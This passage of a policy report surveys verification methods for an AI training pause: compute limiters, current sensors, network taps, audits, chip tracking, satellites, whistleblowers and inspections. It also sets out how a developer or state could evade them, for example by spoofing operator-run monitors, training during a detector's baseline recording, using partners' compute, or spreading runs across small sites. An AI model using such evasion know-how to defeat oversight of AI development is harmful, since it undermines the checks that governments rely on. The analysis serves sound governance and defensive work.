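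Sarbakysh and Moskvin list many other drawbacks of the prototype. They call it "trivially spoofable" because the monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines, so Alder could falsify the readings. They note that the engineering firm Amodo Design has built a limiter that uses dedicated network processors instead. The prototype also takes a reading only every 15 seconds and monitors only some of the channels that could carry data.

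Even loading a model breaks the limit. Sending a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, or 140 gigabytes, would take 39 hours at one megabyte per second. The verifier would need to allow occasional exceptions, perhaps by loading approved models from a server it trusts.

The limits also do not restrict training within a single group. At 40 percent of peak speed, 72 H100s would perform about 9 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. That is less than 1 percent of Alder's 10²⁶ ceiling, so it hardly matters for Alder's pause, but it is close to the 10²⁴ ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

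The test used only four chips, in machines that lacked the fast internal links of a real AI cluster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test the experiments that make up much of a developer's computing, or the many ways large services divide a model among chips. The prototype is good evidence that the basic idea works and that a few weeks of engineering could produce a simple version, but much weaker evidence that the tool would withstand a company with a strong reason to defeat it.

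### Measuring a chip's electric current

A sensor on the power supply doesn't depend on software that Alder controls. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil outside the wire to record 23.4 hours of the current that a chip drew. Kimpson trained a detector only on recordings of permitted activity, either serving a model or idling, so that anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm. The verifier therefore doesn't need examples of prohibited training or of the ways an operator might disguise it.

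The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Used as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes in which Kimpson alternated training with ordinary service, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with a sensor on each of 30,000 chips would have about 3,400 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. A verifier could also ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands of sensors together. Still, the tool would need testing on many chips before anyone relied on it.

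The main weakness is the initial recording of permitted work. If the operator leaves out idle time, the monitor later raises almost constant alarms when the chips are idle, so the mistake is obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can classify training as normal and miss it from then on, with no sign of a fault. The verifier would have to supervise the recording and repeat it whenever Alder introduced a new service.

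### Network taps and recomputation

Network taps copy the data passing along a cable, so they can show what the chips send and receive, and how much. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that engineers can add them to existing data centers, either on internal links or at the boundary with the outside world. A tap at the boundary would help show whether a declared site was exchanging data with hidden ones.

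The traffic contains customers' conversations and the developer's trade secrets, so no developer would let a foreign government read it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, describes a way around this for rival states that trust neither each other's chips nor each other's software. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data. Changing even one character produces a different hash, and nobody can work backward from a hash to the data. At one of Alder's sites, the system would work as follows:

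1. A tap copies everything that enters or leaves a group of chips and calculates a hash for each small batch of data. The verifier receives only the hashes. Alder checks that nothing else leaves the tap.
2. Alder keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it, and a list of what each part was, such as a customer's request and the model's answer.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
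4. Alder supplies the data to a sealed computing facility inside its own data center. There, each side uses its own computers to check the data against the hashes and run the declared model again on the same request.
5. The two sides' computers compare their results. If they agree, the verifier learns only what the parties have agreed to disclose, such as that the sample passed.

If Alder cannot produce the data, or the data doesn't match the hash, Alder fails the check outright. If the second run's result differs from the recorded one, Alder may have used an undeclared model or misdescribed the job, but the equipment may also have malfunctioned. The parties would then investigate, as they would if their computers produced different results.

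Random checks can catch even a small amount of cheating. If one in a hundred recorded answers came from an undeclared model and the verifier checked 500 of them, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3 percent.

If the rate were one in a thousand, the chance would be only 39 percent, but a verifier that checked 5,000 answers would again be almost certain to find a mismatch. The draft relies heavily on this effect, because a state that wants to keep its cheating secret must pass every check. The effect is weaker if equipment also produces mismatches when no one is cheating, since Alder could blame any failure on a fault. The draft therefore proposes that the parties measure ordinary error rates in advance and agree on how an investigation would proceed.

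The checks cover only data that passes through a tap, so the design also requires guards, cable inspections, and sensors for radio signals and sound to prevent any group of chips from communicating another way. The author hopes the whole system will cost less than 10 percent as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent.

Some parts of the design already exist. Stock exchanges and telecommunications companies use network taps, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention prototypes for AI chips from Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo Design in 2026. Researchers at Rice University built a switch that removes hidden messages from network traffic. Researchers have mostly solved the problem of calculating hashes at full network speed, although the draft's author knows of no commercial product that does it. The sealed facility and the complete chain from tap to verdict have been designed but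 not built. The author asks readers to find flaws in the design before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

The design is also easier to apply to serving users than to training. To monitor a service, the verifier can draw a boundary around a few hundred chips, and fairly light traffic crosses it. To monitor training, the verifier would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the much faster links inside it.

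### Reinforcement learning and permitted training

Reinforcement learning weakens any limit based on communication, because it needs so little data exchange. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes three stronger measures in reply. Its author thinks that any one of them would probably make training impractical with current methods:

- The verifier accounts for more than 95 percent of a site's computation. It reruns a sample of customers' requests, measures how much chip time they take, and compares the total for all requests with what the chips could have done. If a site has 10,000 chips and its declared work explains only 8,000, Alder has to explain the rest.
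- The verifier has the chips' memory wiped every few minutes, so that an undeclared model cannot stay there for long.
- Recomputation becomes accurate enough to leave less than 0.01 percent of a site's output unexplained. In current prototypes the figure is about 1 percent.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds, but later added that developing them quickly seemed feasible and that some would probably exist within months. More accurate recomputation and accounting for computation or memory look more promising than frequent wiping. Wiping a single rack reportedly took about 24 hours in an initial test by Amodo Design. The author also expects developers to need at least a year to find training methods that get around these measures, unless AI greatly speeds up their research.

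Most of these tools can confirm only that chips are serving users, but Alder's pause still allows it to train models below the ceiling. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checks that a site only runs permitted models from checks that its training stays within agreed limits. Lui thinks the second kind is probably harder to build, but warns against putting most of the effort into the first. With the tools tested so far, Alder would probably have to do its permitted training at separate, more closely inspected sites and connect its other sites only through slow, monitored links.

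None of these tools would be ready if a treaty began tomorrow. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a writer who disclaims expertise, concludes that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centers to reopen. Governments would then have to choose between an expensive pause that they could check fairly easily and a cheaper one that depended on unproven equipment.

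### Auditing how a company uses its compute

A verifier could also audit the whole company instead of monitoring each cable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose this for companies that agree to slow down, and an auditor could use much the same records to check a pause. The company would take four steps:

1. It logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, who ran it, and the type of chip. For research jobs it also records the code and data, and for jobs that serve a model it records which model.
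2. It converts different chips into a common unit and classifies the jobs, using both AI and human reviewers. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety.
3. It publishes the share of compute that went to each kind of work, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as something other than capabilities work.
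4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66 percent of its compute for capabilities work and 19 percent for serving customers. After it slows down, it uses 20 percent for capabilities work and 51 percent for customers. In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

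The log covers experiments as well as large training runs, so it would show a small research laboratory like the one Alder might run abroad, if it included the laboratory's compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls the build-up of unused methods during a halt to large runs a "software overhang" and adds that other countries could steal those methods.

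Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their audit is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even then. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not a measured error rate, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

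An error of 6 percent would be tolerable for pacing, since under a cap on the share of compute for capabilities it would let a company go only somewhat faster than it had promised. It would not be tolerable for a strict pause. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each used about a million H100-equivalents on average at the end of 2025. If the 6 percent is a share of all the company's compute, a company of that size could have 60,000 H100-equivalents doing something other than what it reported, enough to reach Alder's ceiling in about seven weeks. An auditor of a pause would therefore also need to look for individual large runs in the unexplained compute, and the network and power readings could help with that.

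### Outside compute

Two of the loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen are using compute outside the company and labeling capabilities work as something else. Both can defeat the audit without anyone explicitly lying. If Alder's cloud partner trains the next model, Alder's log can be complete and its published percentages correct, because Alder doesn't have to report the partner's chips. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state in each disclosure that they are not doing this. They also want the disclosure to be in the framework that a company publishes under SB 53, and later to move to a channel with stronger penalties. Alder would then have to make a false statement to hide an arrangement with the partner, but its statement would still be true if the partner continued on its own initiative.

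Buying AI services from a competitor raises a similar problem. Lifland points out that a company could use other companies' models for its own research. The supplier's log would show the work as ordinary customer service, and Alder's log might not show it. An auditor with access to Alder's accounts could look for the payments, but would find none if a partner did the work at its own expense in return for a share of later profits.

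Network limits, current sensors, taps and company logs mainly cover declared compute and reveal little about undeclared chips. If they work, they can still make a hidden run harder by keeping Alder's declared sites out of it. Suppose the run needs 30,000 H100s. If declared sites could secretly supply half, Alder would have to hide only 15,000. Without those sites, it would have to hide all 30,000, along with their electricity supply and staff.

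## Methods for finding undeclared chips and sites

A hidden run of 30,000 H100s needs about 42 megawatts of power, space for the chips, more than $100 million even if Alder rents them, and people who can keep the run going. All of these leave traces. The methods for finding those traces come mostly from arms control and financial policing. Nobody has tried them together on AI chips, so the evidence is largely expert judgment, with a few figures from related fields.

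### Counting chips from the factory

Baker and colleagues would rather account for chips than for electricity, which has too many other uses, or for data and algorithms, which take up almost no space. The verifier records each chip at the factory and follows it to the server maker, the owner and finally the scrapyard. The totals should then balance:

chips made = chips on the register + chips certified as destroyed + chips missing.

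The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give each government 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, with locations, chip types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, because someone might repair them.

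Even a count that missed 1 percent of the world's chips would leave enough uncounted for several frontier training runs, so totals alone cannot rule one out.

Random checks are more sensitive than totals. Baker and colleagues suggest verifying the location and owner of a random sample of chips. Suppose that the register lists 12 million chips and Alder has secretly moved 30,000 of them, or one in 400. If inspectors ask to see 1,000 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

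1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰ = 92 percent.

Some chips will also go missing through carelessness, so the inspectors would have to investigate each case. They would need to arrive before Alder could bring the chips back. Sampling from the register also cannot find chips that were never registered.

The International Atomic Energy Agency does comparable work for nuclear material. Scher and colleagues note that it monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. For AI chips, the closest thing to a real test is Nvidia's inventory of chips at the cloud company Megaspeed, which left more than a third of them unaccounted for.

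### Checking location by signal delay

A register shows where an owner says a chip is. To test the claim, a server at a known place can send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ 200 km × (round trip in milliseconds) ÷ 2.

If a chip replies to a server's message after 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometers of that server, and servers in other places can narrow the area. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. Cable detours and the time the chip takes to sign its reply make the estimate less precise. The method can often confirm which country a chip is in, but not which building.

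Rahman expects that if enough chips reported their locations, the authorities could track down the sites of a distributed run. That seems too hopeful for signal delay alone, which places a chip only within a circle hundreds of kilometers wide, an area with many buildings. Rahman argues more convincingly that if thousands of chips suddenly stopped reporting, the authorities would know something was wrong. Under a related proposal, each chip would need a license that expires unless the authorities renew it, so a chip that stopped reporting would soon stop working.

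Current chips lack these features, and manufacturers can add them later only to chips that already have suitable firmware (built-in software). Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that uses signal delay to locate chips. An evader would not install it. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling such software with security updates, which might work on private owners but not on a determined government.

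Armed forces would object to any system that reveals where their computers are. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes research on data centers in shipping containers, which inspectors could verify before the military moved them to a secret place.

### Satellites and power data

Satellites can detect a large data center by its size, its electrical substation and the heat it gives off. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 14 megawatts. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

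Public satellite images show the power lines that lead to aluminum smelters and desalination plants. These plants use about as much electricity as a large data center, so Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to every smelter to check that nobody had converted it into one. An evader could bury the cables, but satellite images would probably show the digging.

These methods would work well if Alder put all its chips in one place. If it used 40 sites with 750 chips each, every site would draw about one megawatt, as many ordinary businesses do. A 16-chip node draws about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes, and no satellite would pick it out.

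Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because an evader could put a data center underground, underwater or inside another kind of building. But few companies have built one underwater, and their employees might reveal the project. Satellites can therefore help even when they find nothing, since hiding from them may force an evader to involve more people.

### Money and suppliers

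Financial investigators can look for large purchases that don't match a company's declared business, or for many small ones that add up. Rahman considers this method very well suited to detecting distributed training, since a large run needs hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of hardware, plus premises and staff. It would be much less useful for detecting a run just above the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, because such a run needs only two small sites.

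Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement because companies can forge documents, though forgery is riskier when an accountant might report it. They also note that data centers need many specialized parts besides chips. A cooling supplier's orders could reveal a site even if its owner had hidden the chip purchases.

Police could also pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. Scher and colleagues rate such stings very useful for finding clusters of about 16 to 100 chips within their own country, but of no use abroad, where they would violate another country's sovereignty. A government can pay for its own project from a secret budget, as the German army did in the 1920s.

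No one has measured what share of hidden chips financial investigation would find, and Epoch AI's detection rate for smuggled chips is an assumption.

### Whistleblowers

Frontier training involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centers. Any of them might report a violation if they knew about it and had a safe way to do so.

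Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, since a telephone hotline is not safe in a country that suppresses informers. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Each employee would read what the company had declared about their own work and say whether it was true. Scher and colleagues would add asylum for informers and their families, and would void any confidentiality agreement that forbade such reports.

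The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their tips. It awarded about $600 million in 2023, which implies that tips contributed to at least $2 billion in penalties. According to Rahman, the Senate has passed a bill that would pay for tips about chip exports in the same way. The SEC's awards show that paying for tips brings in valuable reports, but nobody knows how many violations went unreported.

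Rahman points out that distributed training is especially exposed to informers, because installing and maintaining hundreds of sites takes more people than running one. But many of those people would know very little. A technician who repairs one 16-chip node sees a legal quantity of equipment and may not know what it is for. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to replace some of the engineers who might have talked, although people would probably still build the data centers and give the orders.

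### Challenge inspections

Most of these methods only raise suspicions, which inspectors must then confirm on site. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. Until then, officials from another member country could watch the site and search anyone who left. Nobody could move 10,000 chips past them, though an operator could erase a lot of data in a day.

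A serious weakness of the draft is that its executive council must approve each inspection by consensus. The council at first consists only of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

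Rahman cites another precedent, the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities. Under the New START treaty, 18 a year was the maximum for each side, and the visits stopped in 2020. Rivals can evidently accept short-notice visits, but this record is a poor guide to searching for hidden sites because inspectors went to sites that the other side had declared.

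Inspecting one site of a distributed run might expose the rest, but it wouldn't stop the training, since newer methods tolerate the loss of nodes. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time. Scher and colleagues' draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so inspecting 101 sites would take more than five years unless the council agreed to raise the limit. A government enforcing the pause on its own companies could search all the sites at the same time.

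### How four assessments compare

The four assessments cover different questions. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and assessed whether each method could withstand a state trying to cheat. Scher and colleagues rated eleven methods by cluster size, with separate ratings for finding chips at home and checking other countries. Harack and colleagues examined which agreements states could verify, and Rahman rated measures separately against states and non-state evaders such as companies. None of them measured how often a method succeeds.

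| Method | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and colleagues, checking other countries | Rahman, companies / states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Core method | States should expand it now | Very useful down to 16 chips | High / medium, with location checks |
| Satellites and power data | Supplement | Satellites crucial for catching incomplete declarations | Very useful from 10,000 chips | No rating |
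| Financial records | Supplement | No rating | Sales records only, as part of chip tracking | No rating, but "very well-suited" |
| Whistleblowers | Core method, effectiveness unclear | Useful, but too unreliable to depend on | Very useful at every size | High / low |
| Inspections | Supplement when looking for hidden sites | Needed for declared hardware | Very useful down to 100 chips | Medium / medium |

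Rahman also rates the limit on memory as medium against both companies and states. Rahman rates caps on internet speed as high against companies and low against states, but rejects them because of the extreme burden on everyone else. Rahman rates monitoring internet traffic as very low against both.

The sharpest disagreement is about whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider them more useful for checking other countries than for finding chips at home, while Rahman thinks they work well against companies and badly against states. The views differ partly because foreign inspectors have few other sources inside a country, so even an unreliable one is valuable to them. Scher and colleagues also assume that a treaty like theirs would exist only if many people were already worried about AI. But German courts in the 1920s imprisoned people who told the truth about secret rearmament, which supports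 Rahman's view.

The assessments also differ on satellites, mainly because they focus on different targets. Scher and colleagues want to secure the largest clusters first, and satellites are good at finding those. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many small data centers will work almost as well as training in a single large one, so a verifier would have to find the small ones too.

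Harack and colleagues say that rules on what data centers compute can't be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues think their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the treaty would switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Harack and colleagues are looking for ways to keep sensitive computing running under inspection, which is much harder.

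### The chance that a distributed run stays hidden

The distributed run that matches GPT-4's compute in Rahman's simulation has 101 nodes. Suppose that each has a 1 percent chance of exposure per year, independent of the others, and that exposing one reveals the whole run. The 1 percent is an illustration and not an estimate. The chance of discovery is

1 − 0.99¹⁰¹ = 64 percent within one year, and

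1 − 0.99²⁰² = 87 percent within two.

The result depends on the number of nodes multiplied by the years they operate. If Alder used 40 sites for six months, or 20 node-years, the chance of discovery would be only 18 percent. But each of its sites would be much larger than Rahman's and so easier to notice. If that raised the yearly risk per site to 5 percent, the chance of discovery would again be 64 percent.

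Investigators may also find a node without realizing it is part of the run. If they recognized only one in ten of the nodes they found, the chance of discovering the 101-node run in the first year would fall from 64 percent to 10 percent.

The sites' risks of discovery are probably not independent, especially when a government protects the operation, because the same police and censors would guard every site and would either succeed nearly everywhere or fail nearly everywhere. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely, and each site's yearly risk is 0.01 percent if protection works and 2 percent if it fails. The average risk is still about 1 percent, but the chance of discovering the operation falls to 44 percent for the first year and reaches only 50 percent after two. Waiting longer hardly helps, because an operation whose protection failed has probably been caught by then.

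Shared risks can also work against the evader. One network engineer may know the address of every site, and one unpaid supplier may have delivered to all of them. Even a run with only two sites has this problem, so the calculation probably understates the risk to the smallest runs. A company is more exposed than a state because it has fewer means of keeping such people quiet.

### Whether governments can fence off AI computing

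Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the idea behind most of these methods, that AI can be controlled separately from the rest of computing. He argues in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025) that what people call AI is a product of the whole digital economy, including its processors, networks, data and software, so a government that tried to control AI would end up trying to control computing in general.

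Harack and colleagues concede that the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips. Rahman has little hope for monitoring internet traffic because the networks that carry training data also carry all other traffic.

Frontier training depends on scarce chips from very few makers. Nvidia designs most of them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and two or three companies dominate production of the special memory AI chips need. China's growing chip industry is the main exception to this concentration. Scher and colleagues add that officials could tell AI chips from phone chips by their memory and their circuits for matrix arithmetic, so tracking AI chips would affect few other products.

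For a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, this answer seems convincing today, because nobody could easily assemble the equivalent of 30,000 H100s from gaming computers. It gets weaker as training methods improve. If their efficiency tripled every year, then after eight years 16 H100s would need about 11 days to train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Scher and colleagues accept that home computers would eventually become dangerous at this rate, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. They would therefore also restrict research on better training methods, including distributed training. If governments were unwilling to restrict this research, Mueller's objection would become stronger each year.

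### Chips sold before tracking began

Monitoring factories does not cover chips that have already left them. Owners may have resold, lost or smuggled some of these chips, and most of the chips cannot report their location. Baker and colleagues hope verifiers could still locate many of them. Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors, then offer owners money or cheap electricity to move their chips into monitored buildings. Under their proposal, governments would also buy broken chips.

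Scher and colleagues would find the largest clusters first. Their deadlines roughly match the time that a cluster of each size would need to reach the treaty's ceiling, if it ran at half of its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Deadline for finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
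| 16 | Two years | Two years |

This schedule leaves inspectors almost no spare time, since an owner who knew the treaty was coming could begin training early. Under Alder's ceiling, which is a hundred times higher, inspectors would have a hundred times as long for each size of cluster, but they would also have to worry more about owners who combined small clusters.

Scher and colleagues argue against ignoring old chips, even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the world's total. Old chips can also be combined with newer ones in a single run. Harack and colleagues treat whether to exempt old and consumer chips as a political choice. An exemption would make an agreement much easier to carry out, but would leave a significant part of AI work outside it, at least at first.

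A hidden stock of chips shrinks as chips wear out. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, 10,000 hidden H100s could do next year what takes 30,000 now. The stock would become more useful to an evader as the pause went on, unless at least two thirds of the remaining chips failed each year.
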